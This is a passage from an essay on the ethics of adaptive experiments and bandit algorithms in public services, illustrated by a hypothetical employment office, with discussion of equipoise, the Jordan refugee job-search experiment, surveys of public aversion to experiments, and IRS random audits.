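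Many of the Michigan doctors would have found it wrong to withhold ECMO, but British experts disagreed, so the British trial could meet Freedman's standard of clinical equipoise.

### Do adaptive odds protect people?

In 2015, Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman argued in *Are Outcome-Adaptive Allocation Trials Ethical?* that adaptive odds have no ethical advantage in trials with two treatments. Equal groups usually give the most information per patient, so a trial with adaptive odds needs more patients to reach an equally reliable answer. Sim points out that although a smaller share of patients get the worse treatment, the total number who get it may be larger. Sim also finds it inconsistent to defend adaptive odds as a benefit to the individual patient, because those who get the worse treatment gain nothing from most people getting the better one.

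Robertson and colleagues ran simulations to see how much the odds matter. In one set, 35% of patients recovered with the better treatment and 25% with the worse one, and each trial had 654 patients. The table shows averages over 10,000 trials.

| Method | Patients on the worse treatment | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 327 | 196 |
| Adaptive odds designed to preserve reliability | 300 | 199 |
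| Thompson sampling | 97 | 220 |

Thompson sampling produced 24 more recoveries than equal odds, a large benefit, but the number of patients who got the worse treatment varied widely. In one trial in forty, it was seven or fewer, which left very little data for comparing the treatments, as in Michigan. In another one in forty, it was at least 505, because early luck had favoured the worse treatment.

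The method in the middle row was a reply to the charge that adaptive odds waste information. It aims to give the better treatment to this share of patients:

√p₁ / (√p₀ + √p₁)

where p₁ is the success rate of the better treatment and p₀ that of the worse one. For a given level of reliability, this share minimises the expected number of failures. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which such a trial was at least as likely as one with equal odds to detect a real difference. However, the formula barely changes the odds. If A gets 50% of people into work and B gets 44%, it sends about 52% to A. The office can therefore keep the full reliability of an equal lottery, or spare most people the worse programme, but this method doesn't let it do both.

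Other replies note that Hey and Kimmelman's argument concerns trials with two treatments and early-stage research, whereas in a trial with many treatments it is natural to assign fewer participants to the ones that do badly. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* (Hey, 2019) accepts that adaptive trials can be more efficient under the right conditions, for instance by testing several hypotheses with the same infrastructure.

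Much also depends on the patient horizon, Robertson and colleagues' term for everyone inside and outside the trial who stands to benefit from its conclusions. For a common heart disease, nearly all of these people are outside the trial, so a reliable answer matters most. For a rare childhood cancer, many of them are in the trial, so the participants' own treatment matters more. An employment office that runs a bandit permanently is an extreme case, because every future jobseeker is also a participant.

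### Rules that limit the loss

Computer scientists have tried to build limits on harm into the algorithm. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), Yifan Wu and colleagues require a system to stay close to the performance of an existing policy at all times:

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

Here μ₀ is the success rate of the existing policy, μ(1) is the true success rate of the option that the first person gets, and so on up to person t. The designer chooses α, the share of the existing policy's successes that the system may give up. Before each decision, a UCB method proposes an option. The system then adds up the lowest plausible success rates for each decision so far and for the proposed option. If the total satisfies the rule, the system uses the proposed option. Otherwise it uses the existing policy.

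Suppose the existing policy, A, gets 50% of jobseekers into work, and the office sets α at 2%. The system may then get one fewer person into work per 100 jobseekers than A would. Before there are any results for B, the system has to allow for the possibility that B helps nobody, so it can send someone to B only after sending 49 people to A. Once the results show that B gets at least 40% of people into work, each assignment to B loses at most a tenth of a job on average, and the system may send 10% of jobseekers there.

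The rule limits only the total loss, so it does not protect individuals. It also lets the allowance build up. After sending 100,000 people to A, the system could send about 2,000 in a row to a programme already shown to be useless and still comply, although a UCB method wouldn't do that.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) applies the margin to every decision separately. In the example, the office could use B only if it were confident that B placed at least 49% of people. This protects each jobseeker's prospects, but a completely new programme could never meet the condition. The office would have to start with small changes to A, such as a shorter course, or get its first evidence from volunteers or another town.

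A minimum entitlement works in a similar way but uses a fixed standard. It would be a simple way to build MacKay's concern into an algorithm. The system may offer option k to a person with characteristics x only if

L(k, x) ≥ m(x)

where L(k, x) is the lowest plausible success rate of the option for people like her, and m(x) is the lowest rate that the office may offer them. If the minimum is 45%, B's 44 successes in 100 rule it out. A more lenient office could exclude an option only when its highest plausible rate fell below the minimum. B would then survive, since its rate could still be as high as 54%. The strict version places the burden of proof on whoever wants to explore, which seems right if falling below the minimum would cost people their rent.

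The economist Yusuke Narita took a different approach in *Incorporating Ethics and Welfare into Randomized Experiments* (2021). The experimenter decides how many places each option has, and the method chooses who gets them, using predictions of what would help each person and what each person wants. Everyone gets the same budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each option. The price of option k for person i is

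b(k) − a × e(i, k)

where e(i, k) is the predicted benefit of the option for her and a is a positive number, so she pays less for an option that is likely to help her. The method adjusts the base prices b(k) until demand matches the number of places, and then draws lots with the odds people have bought. It can also keep everyone's odds away from 0 and 100%, so that researchers can still compare similar people.

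Suppose the office has 100 jobseekers and wants ten of them to try B. B looks 12 points worse than A for 60 of them, but only two points worse for the other 40. An equal lottery among all 100 would lose 0.8 jobs on average, while drawing the ten from those 40 would lose 0.2. Narita proves that no other design with the same number of places could improve some people's expected results, judged by their own preferences and the predicted benefits, without making others worse off. In simulations based on a clean-water experiment in Kenya, Narita's method served households better than an equal lottery and measured the effects about as precisely.

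Narita's method doesn't determine how many places B should have. If everyone prefers A and A has room for everyone, the experimenter still has to justify sending anybody to B.

### The Jordan experiment

The job-search experiment in Jordan by Quinn and colleagues shows how a compromise between learning and helping participants works in practice. Their method, tempered Thompson sampling, gives option d to a person in group x with probability

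(1 − γ) × p(d, x) + γ / k

where p(d, x) is the probability that the option is best for that group, k is the number of options and γ is the share of assignments that the system makes with equal odds. In Jordan, where γ was 0.2, the share of an option that proved best would have approached 85%.

The guaranteed minimum of 5% for each option protects the research but worsens participants' average outcome. Quinn and colleagues prove that in the long run the average loss per person approaches γ times the average gap between the best option and each option, counting the best option's own gap as zero. In the employment office, where γ is 0.2 and the two programmes differ by six percentage points, the average gap is three points. The loss is therefore 0.6 points, or six jobs per 1,000 people, for as long as the office keeps the setting. Quinn and colleagues recommend a larger γ if many people outside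 the experiment will benefit from the results, and a smaller one if the participants are especially vulnerable.

The experiment is also a test case for equipoise. Before it began, Quinn and colleagues asked 20 staff of the International Rescue Committee to predict the results. The typical local employee expected 20% of those who got the cash grant, worth about $92, to have work after six weeks, compared with 2.25% of those who got nothing. Senior staff in New York expected 7% and 3%. If believing that one option is better were enough to rule out a lottery, the experiment should not have included a group that got nothing.

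But the forecasts varied widely, and the local staff's were far too optimistic. After six weeks, 4.9% of the people without help had jobs. The rate was only 0.6 percentage points higher among those given the cash grant, a difference that could easily have been chance. The staff correctly predicted that cash would help most, as later interviews with refugees showed, but they overestimated its effect. This supports Freedman's reluctance to treat the confidence of the people running a programme as knowledge.

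The algorithm did little for the participants, raising employment after six weeks by an estimated 0.2 percentage points compared with an equal lottery, or seven or eight jobs among 3,770 people. For the first six weeks it had no results, so it used equal odds. It then favoured the psychological nudge for several months before moving away from it. By the last week it was assigning the cash grant to almost 60% of Syrian women without a high-school education or work experience.

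The six-week interview was probably the problem. A stranger made the call, and Quinn and colleagues suspect that refugees didn't trust the caller enough to mention informal work. At two months, staff the refugees already knew did the interviews, and cash had raised employment among Syrians by 5.2 percentage points. In a simulation based on the two-month results, 11.2% of people would have had work without help, 12.4% with an equal lottery and 13.4% with the algorithm. The algorithm would have nearly doubled the lottery's benefit to participants, but only because the simulation gave it a better measure of success than the six-week interview.

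### When exploration has to stop

The methods differ most once the evidence is strong. The table again uses the office's two programmes, where 50% of people found work after A and 44% after B.

| Method | Share sent to B after 100 results each | Share sent to B after 1,000 results each |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Thompson sampling | 20% | 0.4% |
| Tempered Thompson sampling, γ = 0.2 | 26% | 10% |
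| Most that a conservative bandit allows, α = 2% | 6% | 11% |

The numbers in the last row rise because the conservative rule allows for the worst plausible case. With 1,000 results, the office can be confident that B isn't disastrous, so it can try B on more people within the same limit on total loss, even though B is now almost certainly worse. The office therefore needs a stopping rule as well as a limit on total loss.

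A simple stopping rule drops B when the probability that it is better falls below a threshold such as 1%. Another compares the cost of exploring with what the office could still gain by learning more. That gain is at most

N × E[max(b − a, 0)]

where N is the number of future jobseekers, a and b are the true success rates of A and B, and E is the average over all the rates that are still plausible. With 10,000 future jobseekers and 100 results for each programme, the maximum gain is about 77 jobs. Sending another 100 people to B would cost about six, so learning more could be worthwhile. With 1,000 results for each, the maximum gain is about a quarter of a job, and the office should stop.

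With a million future jobseekers, however, the maximum gain in the second case is about 24 jobs, so the calculation might favour continuing. Clinical equipoise still requires the office to stop, because no reasonable expert would recommend B. If the office serves enough people, a calculation of total benefit can justify exploring long after the current jobseeker has lost any real prospect of gaining. Equipoise prevents this because it depends on what experts could recommend for her.

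All these answers assume that the programmes and the labour market stay the same. Henderson and colleagues suggest that if they change, a public agency could explore more or give less weight to results from an unrepresentative period. Suppose each result loses half its weight every year. Three years after the office stops using B, B's 1,000 results count as 125, and the probability that B is better has risen from 0.4% to about 9%. Thompson sampling would then start sending people to B again. But the added uncertainty comes entirely from the designer's choice to halve the weights every year. If nothing has changed, the jobseekers sent to B lose six points for no good reason.

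Changing conditions can also make one option look worse while a system is still exploring. Suppose A and B are equally good, and 40% of people find work in January but 60% in June. In January the office sends 100 people to each. Early luck then shifts the assignment odds toward A, and in June the office sends 180 people to A and 20 to B. Even with exactly average results in both months, A's overall record would be 53% and B's 43%, only because a larger share of A's participants arrived in June.

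Robertson and colleagues describe simulations of this problem in trials of 100 patients with two equally good treatments. When success rates rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, trials using a method that strongly favours the treatment that looks better wrongly found a difference almost 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With a method that used less extreme odds, the error rate stayed close to 5%. An office can reduce the problem by comparing only people who arrived in the same month, but it then needs enough people in both programmes every month. This is an argument for a minimum share like the one in Jordan.

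It seems better to stop using B once experts agree that it is worse, and to test it again only for a specific reason, such as a new course provider or a change in local industry. The office could then send 100 people to B alongside those going to A. If nothing had changed, about six fewer of them would find jobs than if they had gone to A. A test of that size would probably detect that B now places 65% of people, but not that it places 52%.

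## Do people object to experiments on the public?

Even if an office stops using programme B at exactly the right moment, the public may dislike how the office learned that B was worse. Some people dislike an experiment because they dislike one of the options in it. Others would accept either option for everybody, but object when an official runs an experiment to compare them. Psychologists call it experiment aversion when people rate an experiment worse than each of the options it compares. If this reaction is common, an office that explores could meet every moral and legal condition and still lose the public's support.

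### Badges, posters and a test of both

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. The studies used short invented stories from nine domains, including healthcare, self-driving cars and poverty relief. In the first study, 413 people recruited online read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters and thinks a safety checklist might help. Each participant read about only one of three decisions: the director prints the checklist on the back of doctors' ID badges, hangs it on posters in the treatment rooms, or runs an experiment that randomly assigns patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster.

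Participants rated the decision from 1, "very inappropriate", to 5, "very appropriate". The average rating was 3.93 for the badge and 4.35 for the poster, but only 2.74 for the experiment. Some participants also learned that after a year the director would treat every patient in whichever way had the higher survival rate. Across six studies, this promise made almost no difference to the ratings.

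Meyer and colleagues found a similar but usually weaker pattern in six of seven other domains, all except basic income. Education and scientific literacy explained almost none of the variation. Clinicians at Geisinger, an American health system, reacted much as the public did. In an earlier survey there, 98% of respondents, most of them clinicians, agreed that good care requires a "learning health system".

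In four of the studies, the researchers also sorted participants' explanations for their ratings. Of those who read about an experiment, 24% complained about experimenting as such, for example by saying it treated people like "guinea pigs", and 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Among the 791 people who read about a single policy, only one complained about experimenting and fewer than 1% mentioned consent, although nobody had asked those patients either. Across all versions, about one in ten participants thought experts already knew, or ought to know, what worked.

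Meyer and colleagues consider this pattern inconsistent, because in both cases the director would impose a method on patients without asking them. Random assignment doesn't seem to be the main objection, since no more than 6% complained about it. In one vignette, patients at a walk-in clinic already get drug A or drug B depending on which doctor is free, so chance decides their treatment with or without an experiment. The dislike was about 30% weaker there but still substantial. But when the researchers repeated that study with mobile-phone users, the dislike was small and just short of statistical significance.

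### Averages and least-liked options

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that averages like these can suggest an aversion that nobody has. Suppose three people rate the employment office's plans on the same five-point scale:

| | A for everyone | B for everyone | The one they like less | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
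| Carla | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

An experiment can get a lower average rating than either programme it compares even if nobody objects to experimenting. Here the experiment averages 3 and each programme averages 4, but Anna gives the experiment a low rating because she dislikes B, and Ben because he dislikes A. None of the three people rates it below the programme they like less.

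Dietvorst and colleagues therefore compare the experiment with each person's least-liked option. They had found no aversion with this test in their own research on experiments by companies. They couldn't apply it directly to the 2019 data because each participant had rated only one option. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the nine scenarios and measured the correlation between the two ratings. They then paired policy ratings from different people in the original data to match that correlation, and treated each pair as one person's ratings. The lower rating in each pair averaged 3.44 and the experiment's rating averaged 3.48, so the apparent aversion disappeared.

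Counting the objections supports the same conclusion. In a scenario about teachers' well-being, 12% of participants objected to one policy, 28% to the other and 32% to the experiment. If few people objected to both policies, nearly 40% objected to at least one, which would be enough to explain the 32%. The same is true, at least approximately, of all seven scenarios.

Dietvorst and colleagues criticized the stories about the hospital and the blood-pressure drugs. Only readers of the experiment version learn that the director knows two ways to prevent deadly infections and will give each patient just one. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes drug A to everyone seems to know what he is doing, whereas one who runs an experiment seems unsure and may be breaking the law. People might be objecting to these details rather than to the experiment.

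Meyer and colleagues did not accept that their analysis contained an error. They thought the critics had reached a different conclusion by combining new data with some of the old. They also defended showing each person one option, arguing that people who hear about a new policy in real life rarely hear about the alternatives.

The stricter test can also miss a real dislike of experiments. Anna likes A and dislikes B, so she has reason to prefer an experiment that gives half the jobseekers A to a policy that gives everyone B. If she rates the experiment and that policy equally, the test counts her as having no aversion. A finding of no aversion therefore doesn't show that people value an experiment for including the better option or for what can be learned from it.

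To settle the dispute, Heck, Chabris and colleagues showed 1,955 people all three options on one page (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, 2020). Each participant rated and ranked the options in one of five scenarios.

| Scenario | Less-liked policy, average rating | Experiment, average rating | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
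| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement savings | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, participants rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. These included genetic testing and retirement savings, where the critics' reanalysis had found no aversion to the experiment. Dislike of a policy can't explain why 24% of participants overall called the experiment inappropriate but neither policy inappropriate. In the new format, everyone could also see both policies, which weakens the objection that only the experiment version reveals the alternatives.

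But the average ratings don't show how divided people were. Across the five scenarios, 44% ranked the experiment worst and 37% ranked it best. In the blood-pressure drug scenario, a clear majority ranked the experiment best, yet it had the lowest average rating because its opponents rated it so poorly. An official could therefore conclude that the public opposed or supported this experiment, depending on whether they looked at average ratings or first choices.

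### Other hospitals and a pandemic

In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023), Nina Mažar and two colleagues tested how far the effect extends. They ran seven online studies about medical experiments, according to *Researchers dismantle research bomb* from Aarhus University, where two of the three work. One study copied an original study exactly and found the same aversion. In the other six, they changed the wording, offered more ways to respond, and recruited people from several Western countries and through other platforms. They found no general aversion in those six.

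Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the successful replication shows that the effect is robust in one sense. They also pointed out that the other studies changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor's decision, used six measures instead of one, and read about past actions instead of present ones. Some of the measures still showed aversion. The long descriptions may also have made participants careless.

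Bas and colleagues are right that these studies don't identify the cause. But if ordinary changes in wording and setting can remove the effect, an employment office can't assume it will meet the same hostility as the hospital director. One change that may matter for policy is giving people a choice. Mažar and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to choose treatment at a hospital that runs experiments, and having a choice may make an experiment more acceptable.

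The pandemic offered another test, since drug trials were widely reported and nobody could claim to know the right treatment for a new disease. Between August 2020 and February 2021, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,909 laypeople and 2,149 clinicians, mostly nurses, for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (2024), using the same format that Heck and colleagues had used. Depending on the vignette, between 28% and 57% of participants rated the experiment below both options, and only 6% to 35% rated it above both. In all 12 combinations of vignette and group, at least as many participants rated the experiment below both options as rated it above both.

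Those figures probably understate enthusiasm for experiments. Someone who gives one option the top score of 5 can't rate the experiment higher, even if she prefers it. Rankings don't have this limit, and 65% of laypeople and 58% of clinicians ranked a trial of two COVID-19 vaccines best.

The differences between vignettes are more informative than the overall figures. On average, laypeople showed no significant aversion to the vaccine or COVID-19 drug trials, but they disliked a comparison of two masking rules. Clinicians responded similarly to the vaccine and masking trials but were averse to the drug trial. Vogt and colleagues suggest that people accepted their ignorance about new drugs and vaccines but thought they already knew what to do about masks. Clinicians, who were treating COVID-19 patients, may have felt they knew more about the drugs or that there was no time to compare them.

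### What voters think of policy experiments

Most of these participants were volunteers from online platforms or staff of a single health system. *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 2,100 members of a panel drawn at random from the Dutch population register. Each person read about four of six policies, all described as having uncertain effects. For each policy, they rated three decisions on a seven-point scale: adopting it, not adopting it, and trying it on a random selection of people, companies or places before deciding. The table shows the percentage who gave each decision a positive rating.

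| Policy | Experiment | Adopt | Don't adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the unemployed find vacancies | 64% | 45% | 14% |
| "Very Irritating Police" | 58% | 49% | 17% |
| Spend more on detecting benefit fraud | 57% | 52% | 16% |
| Make job applications anonymous | 54% | 47% | 26% |
| Monitor big companies' taxes more closely | 54% | 63% | 10% |
| Relax job-search rules for young people on welfare | 47% | 19% | 51% |

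In the scenario closest to the employment office, a company offers to help unemployed people find vacancies. The employment service can hire it for everyone, turn it down, or have it help a randomly chosen group and compare them with the rest. The experiment was by far the most popular choice.

Dur and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine that one of their favourite parties wanted to run policy experiments much more often. About 60% thought this would be good and about 15% thought it would be bad. The survey then presented four common concerns:

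- experiments are unfair because they treat people unequally for a time;
- the people involved often don't know about the experiment and haven't agreed to it;
- the results teach little because circumstances differ and the world keeps changing;
- experiments take too long when the government should act at once.

About a third of respondents agreed with each of the concerns about delay, unfairness and lack of consent. Only about a quarter agreed that experiments teach little, but this concern had the strongest link with opposition to the party's plan. For each extra point of agreement with it, a person's rating of the plan was 0.23 points lower on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.13 for delay, 0.12 for unfairness and 0.06 for lack of consent. Together, the four concerns explained a quarter of the variation in ratings. These voters seem to have cared more about whether an experiment is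 useful than about whether its subjects consent. But people who held one concern tended to hold the others too, so their effects are hard to separate, and a survey at one moment can't show that the concerns cause the opposition.

Respondents showed experiment aversion in the strict sense, rating the experiment below both adopting and not adopting the policy, in only 4% of cases. In the study by Heck and colleagues, 37% of the American participants rated the experiment below both options. Part of this gap comes from the questions. The Americans compared two active policies that most of them liked, while the Dutch compared a policy with its absence, which gave supporters a reason to dislike not adopting it and opponents a reason to dislike adopting it. Someone who strongly dislikes one option is unlikely to rate an experiment even lower. The 4% is therefore weak evidence that aversion is rare,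 and the direct approval ratings are better evidence that experiments were popular.

Respondents underestimated this popularity. Only 38% thought the average Dutch citizen would approve of the party's plan. Dur and colleagues also surveyed 126 Dutch politicians, whose guesses about the average voter were right on average but varied widely. Politicians who had underestimated voters' support themselves expressed more support for experiments after learning what voters thought. The sample of politicians was small and leaned left, and only about a fifth of those invited took part.

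Dur and colleagues report that other researchers have since reproduced the main findings in Australia, Finland, France, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Romania and the United States. The American study, Briscese and List's *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (2024), began with a large experiment which found that a widely used programme did not work. After people learned this, their support for policy experiments stayed high, but their trust in the institutions running the programme fell, especially in their competence and integrity. Explaining the value of unexpected results restored some of that trust. Policymakers, who had expected the programme to work, became less interested in experiments. An employment office may therefore risk losing more trust by publishing that B failed than by admitting that it ran a test.

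### When the choice is real

Survey answers have no consequences, so they may not predict what people would do if their decision had some. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) compared moral judgments with real choices about a German programme that gives poor households vouchers to replace inefficient refrigerators. The options for getting more households to take part included a letter stressing what they would lose by staying out and a reminder placed inside the refrigerator.

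In an online survey of 600 Germans, the researchers worded the question differently for different groups. Among those who considered the refrigerator programme, 39% of people asked which course was morally most appropriate chose a randomised comparison of the letter and the reminder. So did 61% of those asked what they would do if they were in charge and 69% of those asked what a policymaker should do. Each percentage comes from only about 65 people.

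A separate group of 500 Germans then voted on how the programme should treat 200 actual households, and the researchers promised to carry out one vote drawn at random. These voters could also choose to keep the existing letter, but 72% chose the experiment. Among 75 welfare officials and other practitioners who made the same decision, 67% chose it.

Chlond and colleagues conclude that people weigh moral doubts against the value of learning, and that surveys of moral judgment alone understate support for experiments. The increase from 39% to 72% is large and statistically significant. Real consequences don't seem to reduce support, but the study doesn't show that they increase it, because the rise from 61% to 72% is not statistically significant.

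The 39% who chose the experiment may understate how many people found it acceptable, because each person could pick only one option. The voters also had a private reason to want information, since some of them could later earn money by predicting how households had responded. This probably wasn't decisive, because raising the chance of an invitation to the prediction task from 10% to 90% made no significant difference.

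Households in this experiment risked very little, because the worst outcome was a less effective reminder about a voucher. The result is weak evidence of how people would vote if someone could lose a job or a benefit payment because of the experiment.

### Why the answers differ

Surveys can show a majority for or against experiments depending on the question. Asking what is appropriate encourages people to look for something wrong, while asking what they would do also makes them think about what they would learn. Across the six vignettes that Chlond and colleagues used, 28% of people called the experiment the most morally appropriate option, but 42% would have chosen it themselves. Answers also varied by subject, and among those who judged moral appropriateness, 8% picked the experiment for genetic testing, compared with 46% for poverty relief.

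The word "experiment" may put people off less than is often assumed. Dur and colleagues cite a representative German survey in which calling an evaluation an experiment did not make it less popular. They also cite an American study in which respondents, asked how a city should evaluate a programme to remove lead, strongly preferred a comparison without random assignment. Public administrators had a weaker preference for it than the public did.

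*Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* surveyed the public about medical trials that ask for consent only after random assignment. Most respondents found these trials ethically acceptable, whether or not the description used the usual language of randomised trials. They were less comfortable with emotionally charged situations, though their comfort was still fairly high. The trials described tested a common food supplement, so the answers may not apply to riskier treatments.

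Saying that the participants consent reduces the objection but doesn't remove it. Vogt and colleagues report from separate work that people still disliked some experiments after learning that everyone in them had agreed to take part.

Beliefs about what experts know seem to matter more consistently. In the Dutch survey, people liked an experiment best when they had no strong opinion about the policy. In Germany, support for experiments was lower when people thought the policy's effects were already known. The pandemic results fit the same explanation. Many people seem to apply something like equipoise, accepting a comparison when they believe nobody knows the answer.

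People may feel differently about an experiment when it affects their own treatment. In *Study design factors influencing patients’ willingness to participate in clinical research*, patients were less willing to join a trial when they were told that experts didn't know which treatment was better. Random assignment made no clear difference. The uncertainty that makes a trial ethical can put patients off, perhaps because they want a doctor who knows what to do. A jobseeker might accept an experiment as a voter but be unhappy when her caseworker tells her that nobody knows which programme would help her.

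### Exploration by an algorithm

The vignettes and surveys by Meyer, Heck, Vogt, Dur, Chlond and their colleagues describe fixed experiments, in which a director, doctor or minister decides to compare two options and the better one usually becomes the policy. A bandit in an employment office differs from these experiments in several ways that could change people's answers.

The most important difference is that a bandit sends some people to an option that it already estimates to be worse. Meyer and colleagues chose pairs of policies that people found about equally acceptable, and the Dutch survey stressed that the effects were unknown. If people accept experiments because nobody knows which option is better, support should fall as evidence grows that one is worse. But Thompson sampling would by then be sending few people to the worse option, and the public might prefer that to a trial that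 sends half of them there until the end.

A bandit may also run indefinitely. Courts have cared a lot about time limits, but the public may care less. Telling participants that the hospital director would adopt the better method after a year hardly changed their ratings. This is only indirect evidence, because participants who weren't told this had no reason to think the experiment would go on forever.

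It is harder to guess how people would react to a computer system in place of the director. Those who think experts should already know what works might be more forgiving of a system whose purpose is to learn, but they might also be angrier that no person had considered the jobseeker's case.

A survey could test each of these features by describing the same employment office to different people and changing one detail at a time, which would avoid the problem that Bas and colleagues found in the 2023 studies. Some people would read about a caseworker and others about a computer system. The odds could be even or four to one, and the exploration could end after a year or continue. Researchers should survey jobseekers as well as voters, and tell both groups how much worse B looks.

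### Does public opinion make exploration permissible?

A majority can approve of an experiment because other people will bear the burden. Under the "Very Irritating Police" policy in the Dutch survey, officers would constantly follow and check loitering young people and asylum seekers who cause a nuisance. Of the respondents who considered this policy, 58% approved of trying it in randomly chosen police districts. Presumably few of them expected to be followed themselves. A politician can learn something about votes from their approval, but it doesn't refute an asylum seeker's claim that the experiment wrongs him. Similarly, the German voters chose for 200 poor households without knowing what those households wanted.

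People's aversion to an experiment does not show that it is wrong. The complaint that officials are using people to learn is serious when an office sends a jobseeker to a programme it rates as worse than another, but weak when the office compares two programmes that look equally good.

Public opinion can still help the office judge whether an experiment is permissible. If many jobseekers say that a few more weeks without work could cause them to lose their home, the office has learned that its estimate of the possible loss was too low. Objections about consent may also alert it to a right it overlooked. In these cases, the reasons people give should matter more than how many people give them.

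An office should also consider how public reactions affect its work. Jobseekers who no longer trust it may stay away or conceal facts about themselves, and the office would then help them less and learn less. This is a reason to explain the exploration well and perhaps to do less of it. Meyer and colleagues warn that officials who fear objections may run experiments in secret. Fear of objections is a bad reason to hide the exploration, because the objections would remain and the people affected would have no chance to raise them.

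Public acceptance, the third sense of "may", is therefore worth having, but an office has to ask people about the system it plans to run. People who approve of a party that favours more experiments are approving a general idea. A jobseeker can give the office a more useful answer if she knows that one in five people like her will go to the programme with the worse record, and how much worse it is.

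## What happened when agencies and companies explored on the public?

Government agencies and technology companies have explored on large numbers of people, usually without asking them first. Five cases are well documented: American tax audits, coronavirus tests at the Greek border, Facebook's experiment on emotions, Instacart's grocery prices and an update to ChatGPT. Only Greece used a bandit on real people, though researchers have simulated one for tax audits. The other four organizations used random samples or A/B tests.

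### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits between 0.5% and 1.1% of individual tax returns each year. It picks most of them because they look likely to understate the tax owed (exploitation) and picks others at random for research (exploration). *Beyond Ads*, by Henderson and colleagues, observes that many agencies already balance the two without describing it that way. Brazil's federal anti-corruption agency, for example, audited local governments at random. The paper cites an estimate that a machine-learning model would catch nearly twice as much corruption, but an agency that only followed such a model would stop collecting data on governments the model predicts are honest.

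The IRS needs that picture to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it put at $441 billion a year in 2019. The agency also needs it to produce the statistically valid estimates of improper payments that federal law requires, in its case for certain tax credits. In 2018, the White House budget office asked agencies for a margin of error of 3% or better on those estimates, though it has since given them more discretion.

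From the 1960s, the IRS audited randomly chosen returns through the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program to measure how well people complied with tax law. Examiners went through each return line by line, and taxpayers had to document every entry. The IRS planned a new round of about 153,000 returns for late 1995. It cancelled the round that October, facing budget cuts and objections from members of Congress and others about the burden on honest people.

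At that time, the most recent data came from 1988 returns. The IRS used such data to build the formula that scores returns for ordinary audits, so for years the formula could detect only the kinds of misreporting that were common in 1988. Ordinary audits could not supply the missing data, because they cover only returns that already look suspicious.

The National Research Program replaced the old programme, starting with about 46,000 returns for 2001. To reduce the burden, the IRS first checked returns against records it already held, and it accepted some without contacting the taxpayer. The programme later moved to smaller yearly samples. It selects about 15,000 returns a year, though the number has been falling, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). A research audit still checks nearly the whole return, whereas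 an ordinary audit focuses on specific issues.

The IRS tells taxpayers when it has chosen their return at random for an audit, but they can't decline. In the data Henderson and colleagues studied, 53% of randomly chosen audits found less than $200 in extra tax. At that rate, about 8,000 people a year go through a detailed audit although they owe little or nothing more. The IRS has continued the programme and uses its results in the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits.

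### A simulated bandit for audits

Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS staff, asked whether one system could both find unpaid tax and estimate the tax gap. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works in four steps:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The system sorts the returns into groups with similar predictions.
3. It repeatedly draws a group, favouring those with high predictions, and picks a return at random within the group.
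4. After the audits, it weights each result by how unlikely the return was to be selected.

If all returns count equally, the estimate of the average extra tax per return is

(1/N) × Σ r(a) / p(a)

where N is the number of returns, r(a) is the extra tax found on audited return a, p(a) is the chance that the system would select that return, and Σ adds up all the audited returns. As with the reweighting of caseworkers' old files, a result counts for more if it was unlikely to be collected, so returns that look honest keep their proper weight in the estimate even though the system audits few of them.

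Henderson and colleagues tested this system on research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating them as if they were the whole population. No taxpayer was audited because of the system. Each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results only after a delay. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Extra tax found | Average error in the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
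|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| UCB | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The four methods that target suspicious returns found about the same amount of tax, within statistical uncertainty. The greedy method did at least as well as the others, probably because taxpayers vary so much that it kept learning without deliberate exploration. But its estimate of the average was off by 16%, which would be about $72 billion on a tax gap of $441 billion.

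Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimate was almost exactly right on average, but it varied about twice as much from run to run as the estimate from purely random audits. A government that gets only one estimate a year might prefer a method with a small, steady error. Henderson and colleagues reply that many agencies need a method that guarantees an unbiased estimate. They also found a more cautious setting that reduced the spread to 24.5% and cost only about $1 million in tax over the nine years.

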